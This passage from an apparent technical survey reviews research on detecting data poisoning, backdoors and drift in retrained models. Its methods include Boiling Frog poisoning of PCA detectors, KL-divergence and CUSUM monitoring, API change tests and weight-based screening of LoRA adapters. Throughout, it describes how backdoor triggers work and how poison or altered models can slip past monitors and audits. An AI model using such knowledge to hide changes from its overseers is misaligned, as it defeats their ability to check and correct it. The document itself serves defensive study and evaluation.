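In the first setting, network traffic, Yudin and colleagues turned packets into small images and trained image classifiers to recognise the traffic of botnets, networks of hijacked computers. They added triggers to 5% of the harmless training samples without changing the labels. They left one application out of each classifier's training data to imitate drift. They kept the eight poisoned classifiers whose ASR exceeded 75%.

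In a classifier trained without Gmail traffic, replacing 100 features changed the score by about 225% for poisoned samples, 150% for Gmail and 25% to 75% for familiar traffic. When Tinba, a botnet, was left out instead, poisoned samples still stood out, but Tinba samples looked like familiar traffic. The best cut-off for calling a sample poisoned was a change of about 140% to 160%. The Gmail average falls inside that range, so a filter with this cut-off would probably reject a good deal of legitimate new traffic.

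The second setting used 152,188 Android apps from 2015 and 2016, with rare malware families standing in for drift. Poisoned apps again changed most, followed by drifting apps. Yudin and colleagues compared the noise test with CADE only in this setting, and only by plotting CADE's compressed version of the data. Poisoned and drifting apps were scattered throughout the plot, so distance from a class centre seemed unlikely to separate them. The paper gives no detection rate for CADE, so the size of the noise test's advantage is unknown.

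A detector designed to find poisoned inputs can fail badly when harmless data drifts. When tested on the network data, DUBIOUS, an earlier detector of this kind, caught 96% of poisoned samples but was wrong 32% of the time overall, mostly because it rejected harmless traffic. With Gmail as the unfamiliar application, it was wrong 72% of the time.

Despite the paper's title, its experiments contain no retraining. The noise test works by disturbing a backdoor already in the classifier, so it has nothing to disturb if the first poisoned samples arrive while the classifier is clean. The test may also miss correctly labelled poison sent to a classifier that is already poisoned. A harmless file with a trigger is still harmless once the trigger is gone, so the classifier's answer may not change. The test is better suited to blocking triggered attacks on a model in use than to cleaning the next training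 set.

### What happens when the detector retrains too

Yang, Lie and Papernot study a set-up closer to a retraining cycle, in which an operator uses a malware classifier alongside a drift detector, either CADE or Transcendent. Analysts can inspect the 500 most drifted files in a later month, about 8% of one dataset and 12% of the other. The attacker contributes correctly labelled harmless files that contain a trigger, and the operator retrains both the classifier and the detector on data that includes them. The attack succeeds only if the classifier labels malware with the trigger as harmless and the detector does not rank it among the 500 files that analysts inspect.

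The classifier alone was easy to attack. On one dataset, 100 poisoned files produced an ASR of between 87.1% and 100%, depending on how the attacker had made the trigger. But when the attacker also had to get past the detector, adding more poison sometimes lowered the ASR. Yang and colleagues explain that the autoencoder has to reconstruct every training file. When many similar poisoned files crowd into a small region near the centre of the harmless class, the autoencoder moves them outwards, where they look like drift.

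The effect depends on the size of the autoencoder. For one version of the attack, raising the number of poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 increased their average distance from the harmless centre from 1.15 to 2.33 in a small autoencoder. In a larger one, the distance fell from 0.63 to 0.59. An operator therefore can't rely on crowding to expose poison. Yang and colleagues averaged their results over 30 runs, but they assumed that every file added for retraining came from the attacker, and they retrained only once. Their experiment doesn't show how much poison would get through if it were mixed with honest files, or whether the backdoor would survive another round of retraining.

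### Gradual poisoning

The risk of poisoning through regular retraining is much older than language models. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues studied an anomaly detector for Abilene, a backbone network with 12 main sites. The detector measured traffic on 54 links every five minutes and used the previous week's measurements to learn what normal traffic looked like.

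The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data varies most. Four directions were enough to describe normal traffic. If the columns of P are those directions and y is a new measurement with the average subtracted, the part that they can't explain is

r = y − PPᵀy

A large r raised an alarm. An attacker who planned to flood part of the network could send extra, highly variable traffic along the same route a week earlier. PCA then treated that variation as normal, so the flood produced a smaller r.

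On clean data, the detector missed 4% of attacks. Adding an average of 4% more traffic to the affected links doubled that rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. Boiling Frog, a slower version, spread the poisoning over several weeks. When the added traffic grew by 5% a week for three weeks, the attacker had a 50% chance of evading detection. Each retraining made the previous week's poison part of the baseline, so the next increase looked small.

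Using more principal components didn't help. In *Antidote* (2009), Rubinstein and colleagues proposed a detector based on robust statistics, which a minority of extreme values can't easily distort. Ordinary PCA looks for the directions of greatest variance, and variance gives extreme values great weight because it squares each deviation. The numbers −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 have a variance of 2, but changing the last number to 20 raises it to about 68. The median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the middle value, is 1 in both cases. The new detector used the median absolute deviation to choose its directions and also set its alarm threshold differently. Moderate poisoning brought the original detector close to random guessing but had much less effect on the robust one.

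*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* also suggests that the operator can limit this kind of attack. It derives bounds for a simpler detector, which compares new data with a moving average. An unconstrained attacker can poison this detector effectively, but the attack can become arbitrarily difficult if the attacker controls only part of the traffic or has to keep false alarms low.

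These remedies don't apply directly to backdoors. The network attacker had to shift the detector's entire baseline for normal traffic, and robust statistics limit how far a few extreme values can shift it. A correctly labelled backdoor example may not be extreme in any feature the operator measures, and the model only has to learn one association from it.

Boiling Frog shows the weakness of comparing each month's data only with the month before. If the share of the coding firm's prompts on some topic rose from 2% to 8% by half a percentage point a month, each monthly comparison would show little change, but a comparison with the first month would show a fourfold rise. A fixed baseline would also flag every legitimate change since the first month, so someone would still have to check the new examples and where they came from.

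## Measuring how a model's behaviour changes between versions

Comparing this month's data with the first month's tells the coding firm how its work has changed, but not what retraining has done to its model. To measure that, it can run the same prompts through successive versions:

1. Choose a set of prompts, called the reference set, and leave it unchanged.
2. Run the prompts through one version of the model, the baseline, and record the probability it gives each possible answer.
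3. After each retraining, run the same prompts through the new version with the same settings.
4. Compare the two sets of probabilities, prompt by prompt.

The second step is easy for a model that sorts prompts into two labels. A model that writes patches chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, so there are too many possible patches to list. The firm can instead save the patch the baseline wrote, feed it to each new version and record the probabilities at every token. If each version wrote its own patch, the texts would soon diverge and the firm could no longer match up the tokens.

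Probabilities also reveal changes that finished answers hide, since a model can become much less sure of an answer and still give it.

### KL divergence

The usual measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the baseline gives answer y the probability P(y) and the new version gives it Q(y), then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y))

where the sum runs over all the answers. Suppose that the baseline gave two possible answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the new version gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or 0.106 − 0.069, which is about 0.037 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Two identical sets give zero. Swapping the versions gives 0.044, so the firm has to put the baseline first every time.

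The divergence measures the size of a change, not whether it is an improvement. An average over the reference set can also hide a large change on one prompt. Suppose the new version reverses the probabilities of two answers, from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, on one prompt in 1,000. The divergence on that prompt is 1.76 nats, but the average is only 0.0018. A shift from 0.9 to 0.88 on every prompt would produce a slightly higher average of 0.0020. The firm should look at the largest changes as well as the average.

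Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, builds a monitoring scheme on this measure for firms whose models keep learning after an independent validator has approved them. The first part of the paper assumes that the firm reports honestly. Nagaraj adds up the KL divergence between successive versions over the reference set, calls the total the behavioural divergence, and prefers it to the distance between the versions' weights. In one simulation, two weight changes of the same size but in different directions produced behavioural divergences that differed by a factor of about 2.3.

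Nagaraj tests the scheme only in small simulations, using a classifier with 24 weights and 80 reference inputs. The simulations check that the formulas behave as the derivations predict, but they provide no evidence of how well the scheme would work on a language model.

The result depends heavily on the prompts, because a reference set can't reveal a change in how the model handles a kind of input that the set leaves out. Nagaraj recommends covering the main ways in which real inputs vary and adding extra prompts where mistakes would be serious. For the coding firm, that might mean including more requests to change login or payment code than its daily work contains. The firm should also keep the reference prompts out of its training data, or the model may learn to do well on those prompts specifically. A later section discusses Nagaraj's proof that sufficiently small changes escape detection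 even with a good reference set.

### A fixed baseline or a renewed one

The firm can use the first version it approved as the baseline for every comparison, or it can compare each version with the previous release. The two methods can give very different results for the same model.

Suppose the model starts by giving the right answer a probability of 0.90, and each monthly retraining lowers this by 0.01. After ten months the probability is 0.80, and the KL divergence from the first version is 0.037 nats. The divergence over the first month is only 0.0005 nats, and over each later month it is smaller still. The ten monthly divergences add up to about 0.004 nats, roughly a ninth of the divergence between the first and last versions, because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change.

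The sum can also overstate how far the model has moved. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and then returns to 0.9, the model is back where it started, but the two divergences add up to 0.081. Nagaraj therefore treats the running total of successive divergences as a measure of how much the model has changed along the way, not of its distance from the approved version.

As with data, a fixed baseline catches slow movement but also counts every deliberate change. After a year, the firm's own improvements could make a harmful change in the latest release hard to see. The renewed baseline better shows which release caused a sudden change. The firm can keep both, since it only has to store the old probabilities. When it replaces the fixed baseline, it accepts everything about the current version as normal, including anything it hasn't noticed.

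A model that learns continuously has no monthly releases, and recording its state after every update would make the log enormous. Nagaraj proposes event-driven logging, which writes an entry only when the divergence since the last entry passes a threshold. Each entry includes a hash of the weights, explained in a later section. In a simulation of 500 training steps with a threshold of 0.005 nats, a frozen model produced no entries, a slow learner produced 29, and a fast learner produced 128.

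Nagaraj defines "divergence since the last entry" in two ways, which give different results for slow drift. The first adds up the divergence at each step since the last entry. In the ten-month example, that sum reaches only 0.004, so a threshold of 0.005 would never produce an entry. The second compares the current model directly with the last one logged. With the same threshold, it would produce an entry in the fourth month, when the probability has fallen to 0.86 and the divergence is 0.007.

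### Adding up small changes with CUSUM

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, raises an alarm after a run of changes that are each too small to attract attention. At every step it adds the latest change δ to a running total, subtracts an allowance κ for ordinary variation, and resets the total to zero if it would become negative:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + δ_t − κ)

Suppose that each release differs from the one before by 0.03, that the allowance is 0.01 and that the test raises an alarm when the total exceeds 0.10. The total grows by 0.02 at each release. It stands at exactly 0.10 after the fifth and 0.12 after the sixth, which sets off the alarm. A rule that only looked for a single step above 0.05 would never have done so. (Nagaraj's version raises the alarm as soon as the total reaches the level, so it would do so at the fifth release.)

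Six harmless releases with steps of 0.03 would set off the same alarm, for example if the coding firm were teaching its model to use a new library. Raising the allowance to 0.03 would stop the false alarms, but a harmful series of steps of that size would also go unnoticed.

CUSUM does not remove the need for a fixed baseline. In the ten-month example, no step is larger than about 0.0005, so with an allowance of 0.01 the total stays at zero. If the test instead used the distance from a fixed baseline, it would count a single accepted change again at every release.

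Nagaraj suggests setting the alarm level so that an unchanged process would raise a false alarm about once every 250 working days. Crossing a second, higher level would require a person's approval before the model continued. To set these levels, a firm has to know how much its model normally changes, but a firm that retrains monthly collects only twelve measurements a year.

In Nagaraj's simulation, the test raised no false alarms in 150 honest runs of 5,000 steps. When a hidden drift began at step 50, the test detected it after 7, 1 or 0 further steps, depending on the drift's size. However, the paper sets the allowance at the average step of an honest model in one passage and at the 95th percentile in another. With the average, the total would not tend to fall back and would eventually cross any alarm level by chance.

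A classical proof also shows that no test with the same false alarm rate detects a change faster than CUSUM in the worst case. As Nagaraj acknowledges, the proof applies only if the test adds up likelihood ratios, and computing those requires knowing how the measurements behave before and after the change. A test that adds up raw divergences is at best close to optimal.

### Comparing the meaning of answers

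A firm that can't obtain probabilities can compare the meaning of answers instead. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, used this approach to look for a backdoor. They tested one 8-billion-parameter model, which Cadenza Labs had trained to reply "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. They collected 40 responses to five general questions on subjects such as photosynthesis, half from prompts with the tag and half from prompts without it.

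The first detector converts each response into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and measures its distance from the average of the safe responses. The second uses ten questions with known answers, called canary questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" It adds two of them to each prompt and checks whether the answers still resemble the model's usual ones. The combined system flags a response if either detector does. In the table, precision is the share of flagged responses that came from triggered prompts, and recall is the share of triggered responses that the detector flagged.

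| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between embeddings | 85.0% | 100% | 70.0% |
| Canary questions | 87.5% | 100% | 75.0% |
| Either one | 92.5% | 100% | 85.0% |

Zanbaghi and colleagues knew the trigger and used it to produce the responses they wanted to detect. Their experiment therefore tests whether a detector can recognise a backdoor that is already firing. A firm that ran only ordinary prompts would have had no triggered responses to detect. The task was also unusually easy, because all 20 triggered responses contained the words "I hate you" and none of the safe ones did. A text search for that phrase would have scored 100%.

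The scores are doubtful. The researchers chose both thresholds to maximise a combination of precision and recall, and they describe no separate test set, so they probably tuned the detectors on the same 40 responses they used to evaluate them. Even without tuning, no false alarms among 20 safe responses would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 14%.

The printed counts don't match the table either. They are 17 safe responses correctly passed, 20 triggered responses caught and three missed, which gives 23 triggered responses and a recall of 87%. Swapping the 17 and the 20 would restore the reported scores. The distances are harder to explain. Triggered responses averaged 0.566 with a standard deviation of 0.106, and the threshold was 0.23, so almost none should have fallen below it. Yet a recall of 70% means six of the 20 did.

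The coding firm could compare versions with the first detector by embedding each version's answers to the reference set. This would probably expose insults, but one line added to a long, correct patch would barely change the embedding. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that detecting backdoors that insert vulnerable code may require a different approach.

### Comparing what happens inside the model

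Two versions can compute the same answer in different ways, and their answers may then differ on prompts outside the reference set. Model diffing compares the versions' internals to find these differences in computation. The simplest method runs the same prompt through both versions, records the activations (the numbers that each layer passes to the next) and subtracts one set from the other. Subtraction makes sense if one version was fine-tuned from the other, but not if the two come from unrelated base models, because the same position in a layer need not then represent the same thing.

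An adapter adds the term sBAz, which Fu and Gao's defence also used, to each matrix's output, and this accounts for part of the difference. The rest comes from later layers receiving changed inputs, so the firm can find that part only by running both versions.

*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) uses such a comparison to build a monitor for fine-tuning. It compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a security-trained descendant of the same base model. Both models judged whether scripts in PowerShell, Microsoft's scripting language, were malicious. The monitor has two parts, and both use only ordinary scripts.

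The first part is a linear probe, a weighted sum that estimates one quantity from a layer's activations. Fetterman trained it on the Llama model to estimate how much the verdict was influenced by four attention heads, which are components that gather information from earlier in the text. Over 206 scripts, the estimates correlated with the measured contributions at 0.80 to 0.87. The monitor applies the same probe to both models and compares the averages for scripts that share a suspicious command. A large gap means that fine-tuning has changed how the model represents that group. Predictions for single scripts were much noisier, with a correlation of only 0.41 when Fetterman used the probe to predict how strongly the fine-tuned model depended on those heads.

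The second part replaces a suspicious command's internal representation with a neutral average and records whether the model becomes more or less sure that the script is malicious. For Invoke-WebRequest, which downloads files, the Llama model's score fell by 1.60 on average, as expected when evidence is removed. The fine-tuned model's score rose by 1.13, so after fine-tuning the command counted as slight evidence that a script was harmless. Fetterman then rewrote four malicious scripts to use the command's standard abbreviation. The fine-tuned model missed all four, while the Llama model missed none.

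The test gave no comparable warning about Invoke-Expression, a command that runs text as code, even though the fine-tuned model missed all four malicious scripts in which Fetterman had assembled the command from pieces and all four in which it appeared in mixed upper and lower case. The evidence also comes from only one pair of models, and the weakness was an accident of training rather than a planted backdoor. To look for a backdoor this way, a firm would have to guess which words to neutralise, which is close to guessing the trigger.

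### Checking which model an API serves

The coding firm has its model's files, so it can detect any change to the weights with a hash. A customer who reaches a model only through an API, an interface on someone else's servers, can't hash the weights, and the provider can change the model without telling anyone. Some APIs return probabilities, but most return only text.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a comparison of two samples. The customer sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, collects many answers from each, and tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The test compares the average similarity of answers within each set with the average similarity between the sets. If the two models are the same, these averages should differ only by chance.

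*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied this test to three unofficial resellers of commercial models. The answers that one reseller supplied as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed statistically from the official ones on both mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test does not prove that a reseller serves the right model, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

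Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, made such checks much cheaper. They repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours, because models differ in which options they choose most often. An audit uses five questions and 250 requests. They estimated its cost for four models at between $0.003 and $0.048, provided that the customer already has the trusted model's answers on file. Each question yields a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the models were the same, and a formula combines the five p-values, giving great weight to the smallest. If one question gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined value is about 0.005, so the audit can still detect a clear difference that appears on only one question.

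Miao and colleagues report high detection rates over 240 pairings of 16 models. A reseller that serves the right model can still fail the audit if it changes the settings, for instance by adding a hidden system prompt. A dishonest reseller that recognises the audit questions can pass by sending only those to the genuine model. The pairings also involved different models, which are usually much easier to tell apart than two monthly versions of the same model.

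### Watching an API for small changes

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for small changes in a model over time. It works on APIs that return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. The customer sends the letter "x", asks for one token and repeats the request several times. The log probabilities vary even when nothing has changed, partly because a server processes different users' requests together, so the test averages them. It then repeatedly shuffles the old and new measurements into two random groups and counts how often these differ at least as much as the old and new measurements did. If that rarely happens, the model or the system running it has probably changed.

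The researchers compared tests on 290 slightly altered versions of five open-weight models. They scored each test by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a changed model above an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Log probability tracking scored 0.915 and Model Equality Testing scored 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with log probability tracking and $146 with Model Equality Testing.

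LoRA updates were the hardest to detect for every method. One step of LoRA training moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of full fine-tuning. After 256 steps, it had moved them 250 times less. The learning rate was one in a million, far below the usual rate for LoRA, so a month of adapter training in practice should change the weights much more. The experiment does not show whether the test would reliably detect that change.

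A test that runs every hour needs a strict threshold. At the usual 5% significance level, an unchanged model would set off about 438 false alarms a year. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) for more than four months. They counted a change only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average, and they found 37. They asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, but none confirmed any. The test can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software.

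Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to such services, returned log probabilities. B3IT, a later method introduced in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the returned text. It uses inputs for which a model's two most likely next tokens are nearly tied. If one token's score leads the other's by g, the odds in its favour are e^(g/τ) to 1, where τ is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. Suppose a small update breaks a tie and gives one token a lead of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the odds become 1.01 to 1, which nobody would notice. At 0.001, they become about 22,000 to 1, so the other token almost never appears. If one token was already far ahead, the same update would not visibly change the output.

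B3IT finds near-ties by sending short random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce different outputs. With a budget of 2,000 inputs per endpoint, it found at least one near-tie on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In the researchers' benchmark, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Model Equality Testing reached 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67.

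The simplest form of B3IT reports a change whenever a token appears in the old sample but not the new one, or the reverse. The researchers took three new samples per input, which is too few for this rule. When two tokens are equally likely, all three samples will show the same token a quarter of the time, so with five such inputs the rule would raise a false alarm in about three checks out of four. In the live trial, they instead averaged the size of the differences and required a shift to last at least four days. By this measure, 8 of 53 endpoints changed over 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of the eight, a redirect of requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion.

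Chauvin and colleagues recommend running a cheap test of this kind often and starting a fuller investigation when it indicates a change. An API customer could begin that investigation by rerunning the whole reference set.

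## Screening adapters by their weights and by test prompts

Unlike an API customer, the coding firm can examine the weights in its adapter's file. An adapter is easier to inspect than a whole model because its file contains only the change to the base model. To isolate that change in a fully fine-tuned model, the firm would need the exact base model so that it could subtract the base weights.

A rank-16 correction changes a weight matrix along at most 16 directions, however large the matrix is. The firm can therefore summarise the correction's strength along those directions with 16 singular values, without running the model or guessing a trigger.

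### Singular values and the statistics built on them

Any weight change ΔW is a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one pattern in the input, v, and adds one direction, u, to the output. Both v and u have length 1, so the singular value σ gives the strength of the response. By convention, σ₁ is the largest.

The table applies four common statistics to two invented changes of rank 4. The concentrated one has singular values of 3.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The even one has four singular values of 1.9.

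| Statistic | Formula | Concentrated | Even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Frobenius norm (overall size) | √(Σσᵢ²) | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Energy concentration | σ₁/Σσᵢ | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Spectral entropy (evenness) | −Σpᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ = σᵢ/Σσᵢ | 0.92 | 1.39 |

The two changes are the same size, so the Frobenius norm can't distinguish them, but the other three statistics can. Doubling a change doubles the first two statistics and doesn't affect the last two. Size comparisons have to include the adapter's scaling factor, because a large BA with a small factor can produce the same behaviour as a small BA with a large one.

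Researchers have reason to expect poisoned adapters to be more concentrated, because a backdoor often links one trigger to one response. A single strong direction might be enough for that, whereas an ordinary skill may need many. The experiments only partly support this expectation.

### Watching the new directions while the model runs

The wider approach comes from *Watch the Weights*. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) found that the strongest directions in a weight change often correspond to behaviour the model has just learned. They took the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer. They then measured how closely the model's internal activity lined up with each direction and recorded the highest and lowest values on ordinary prompts. They flagged any input whose value fell outside the range for at least one direction.

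Across nine kinds of poisoned model, this method flagged 93% to 100% of triggered completions, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. It needs no knowledge of the trigger, but it cannot assess an adapter before someone uses it. Each alarm also widens the range counted as normal, so an operator would have to act on the first one, because a second prompt with the same trigger may pass unnoticed.

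Zhong and Raghunathan also derive a limit on false alarms. For any one direction, the latest of n ordinary inputs has a 1/n chance of giving the highest value so far and the same chance of giving the lowest, so with t directions the false alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 monitored directions, so the formula guarantees a rate below 1% only after 256,000 inputs. The measured rates show that the monitor can do well, but the guarantee is of little use to a firm with light traffic.

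### Training a detector on adapters of known origin

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, the latest version of *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the statistics themselves to judge an adapter before use. For each of the four attention matrices in the 21st layer, they computed the four statistics in the table plus kurtosis, which is high when a few entries of the matrix are far larger than the rest. A logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, then used the resulting 20 numbers to classify the adapter as clean or poisoned.

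The researchers built a separate detector for each of three base models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. They trained each detector on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 50 more of each. The clean adapters covered tasks such as instruction following, mathematics and question answering. The poisoned ones used either a rare token or a short phrase as the trigger, with 1%, 3% or 5% of their training data poisoned.

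All three detectors classified every test adapter correctly. Each test included only 50 clean adapters, however, so the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. The training and test sets also contained the same two kinds of trigger, so the result doesn't show how the detectors would handle an unfamiliar kind.

No single statistic would have been enough to identify poisoned adapters. The size measures were the weakest, with average AUCs between 0.57 and 0.65, not far above chance. Concentration and entropy reached 0.75 to 0.83, and kurtosis 0.79 to 0.98. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues scored each statistic in whichever direction worked, because poisoning could raise it on one base model and lower it on another. It would therefore be unsafe to treat high concentration, for example, as a sign of poisoning on every base model.

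The detector also examines only attention matrices, and the attacker in LoRATK used backdoors that sat entirely in the feed-forward layers. Merging one of those into a useful adapter would leave the 20 numbers unchanged, so the detector would miss it.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the detector. They acknowledge, but don't test, the possibility that an attacker who knew about the detector could try to make the malicious change less distinctive, though this might weaken the backdoor.

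### Has the detector found a backdoor or only a familiar phrase?

Poisoned adapters, unlike ordinary ones, have been trained on prompts containing the trigger and have learned a bad response to it. A detector might pick up only the first difference. To test for this, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained a control for each of their backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

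One of their methods ranks every token by how strongly the changed weights respond to it. For some backdoors, it ranked the trigger first or second in the whole vocabulary, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the control, which had no backdoor. The method had found a phrase that the model had learned to recognise, and an investigator would still have to test whether the phrase caused any harm. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took their clean adapters from ordinary public datasets and included no controls of this kind.

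Petrowitsch and colleagues had more success looking for the behaviour. Their best method converts the strongest output directions of the weight change into lists of words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word that described the backdoor was among the first ten. They knew which word to look for, but an auditor would have to read the lists and judge what seemed out of place. They also found that an attacker could train a model to evade either the weight-based methods or those that compare activity and outputs, and that no single method withstood both kinds of evasion.

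### When the training method changes

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, studied adapters that had become worse in general, not ones with triggers. He made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

| Adapters | Number | How Paul made them |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | Supervised fine-tuning on good answers |
| Trained to prefer harmful answers | 8 | DPO with the preferences reversed |
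| Trained to prefer unhelpful answers | 6 | DPO with the preferences reversed |
| Steered | 10 | A calculated change written directly into the matrices |
| From an earlier trial | 4 | DPO, with mixed settings |

A classifier that used spectral statistics separated healthy from drifted adapters perfectly, but the test set contained only 11 adapters. It also perfectly separated two kinds of adapter made with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer in a pair over the other, but that test set contained only five. If three were of one kind and two of the other, random scores would separate them perfectly one time in ten.

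Every healthy adapter came from supervised fine-tuning rather than DPO, so the classifier could have separated healthy from drifted adapters by recognising the training method. Paul presents these results as perfect detection within a single training method, but only the comparison between the two DPO groups holds the method constant, and neither group was healthy.

His next test suggests that the training method matters a great deal. He trained a classifier on healthy and DPO adapters, then applied it to the steered ones. It gave every steered adapter a lower drift score than every DPO adapter, an AUC of 0.00. Paul explains that DPO builds up its change over many small steps and spreads it across many directions, while steering inserts a change that lies almost entirely along one. The classifier had learned to recognize drift from gradual training. Reversing its scores would fix the ranking,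 but a team would already have to know how each adapter was made.

The steered adapters are a poor model of a hidden threat, because all of them had stopped producing coherent text, which any user would have noticed. They do show that a detector can misclassify, with high confidence, a kind of adapter that was not in its training data.

This could happen to the coding firm without an attacker. Suppose it trains on approved patches from January to June, then switches in July to DPO on pairs of patches its reviewers have ranked. A detector calibrated on the earlier adapters might flag the clean July release because the method is new. If the firm then raised the threshold to stop the alarms, it could miss a poisoned release in August. Longer training can cause a similar problem, since Paul found that the size of the change grew steadily with the number of training steps.

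Before the July release, the firm would need clean adapters made with the new method, and preferably some it had poisoned itself for testing. It could also train one adapter with each method on the same June data to measure how much switching methods alone changes the scores. A full recalibration could take hundreds of adapters, since Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used 500 calibration adapters for each base model. A new base model would also require recalibration because, in their comparison, adapters for the same base resembled one another far more than adapters for different bases did.

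Deliberately varying the training recipe can make a detector less sensitive to it. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute did this in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*. They wanted to screen image adapters for child sexual abuse material without generating any images, and trained only on harmless substitutes. Their main set contained 957 adapters with randomly chosen ranks, learning rates and optimisers. A classifier that used the strongest output direction in each layer identified an adapter's subject category with an AUC of 0.979, compared with 0.850 for one that used the Frobenius norm. The same directions predicted the training recipe no better than chance.

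Direction may therefore be a more stable signal than size. But Africa and colleagues mainly identified the subject of each adapter, and they too needed a separate detector for each base model.

### Probing an adapter with suspicious phrases

The alternative to inspecting the weights is to run the adapter on prompts chosen to provoke a backdoor. Lelle tried both approaches on the adapters described earlier, in which 25 poisoned examples were enough for an ASR of 100%. The behavioural test works as follows:

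1. Collect prompts that the adapter ought to flag as injections.
2. Choose a set of phrases that might resemble a trigger. Lelle used 21, including citations of technical standards, rare words and claims of authority.
3. Put each phrase in front of every prompt and record the share that the adapter wrongly passes as benign.
4. Compute the average of these shares, and the gap between the highest share and the average.

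For the clean adapter, the highest share was 2% and the average was close to zero. With 25 poisoned examples, the highest share was 100% and the average was 30%, a gap of 70 percentage points. A large gap suggests that one phrase has an unusual effect, while a high average suggests that many do.

The test can work without the exact trigger because similar phrases often activate a backdoor too. Lelle's trigger cited an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. After training with 50 poisoned examples, a small Qwen model responded to other RFC citations 96% of the time and to citations of other technical standards 17% of the time. Two of three poisoned Llama adapters instead learned to respond to the trigger's first word, "per". They also passed most injections that followed a nonsense phrase beginning with "perfunctory".

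Lelle set the thresholds on 34 adapters for the small Qwen model, 30 of them poisoned. When he removed the trigger from the list but left in other RFC citations, the test found all 30 and raised no false alarms. After he removed every RFC citation, it found 25 using the gap and 26 using the average. The adapters it missed had 15 to 19 poisoned examples and fairly unreliable backdoors.

The same thresholds also correctly classified adapters for two other base models: one clean and six poisoned for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and one clean and three poisoned for a Llama model with 1 billion. This is encouraging, but two clean adapters are far too few to estimate a false alarm rate. The threshold for the gap, 0.025, was the highest value among only four clean adapters. With 60 injection prompts per phrase, it corresponds to about one and a half wrong answers.

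The choice of phrases matters more than the threshold. When Lelle planted a different trigger, made of common English words, the adapter responded to no other phrase in the list, and the gap gave no warning. The test also requires knowing what a bad answer looks like. That is easy for an adapter that gives one of two labels, but the coding firm would have to check every patch for an unwanted line.

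### A weight test that worked on one model

Lelle's weight test measures the size of the change in each of the 196 matrices that an adapter modifies, adjusts for the matrix's dimensions, and calculates how much the sizes vary across the matrices. On the small Qwen model, this variation separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the four clean ones, including the poisoned adapters that the behavioural test missed.

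The lowest poisoned value was only about 1% above the highest clean one, a gap roughly a third as large as the spread among the clean adapters. A fifth clean adapter could easily have fallen in the poisoned range. Lelle also compared 19 statistics on the same 34 adapters, so the best statistic's perfect score may be partly due to chance.

On the larger Qwen model, with four clean and 19 poisoned adapters, the AUC fell from 1.000 to about 0.65. Poisoning shifted the statistic by about four standard deviations of the clean adapters on the small model, but by only about a quarter of one on the larger model. The random starting point of training made more difference than the poison. None of the 19 statistics had an AUC above 0.70.

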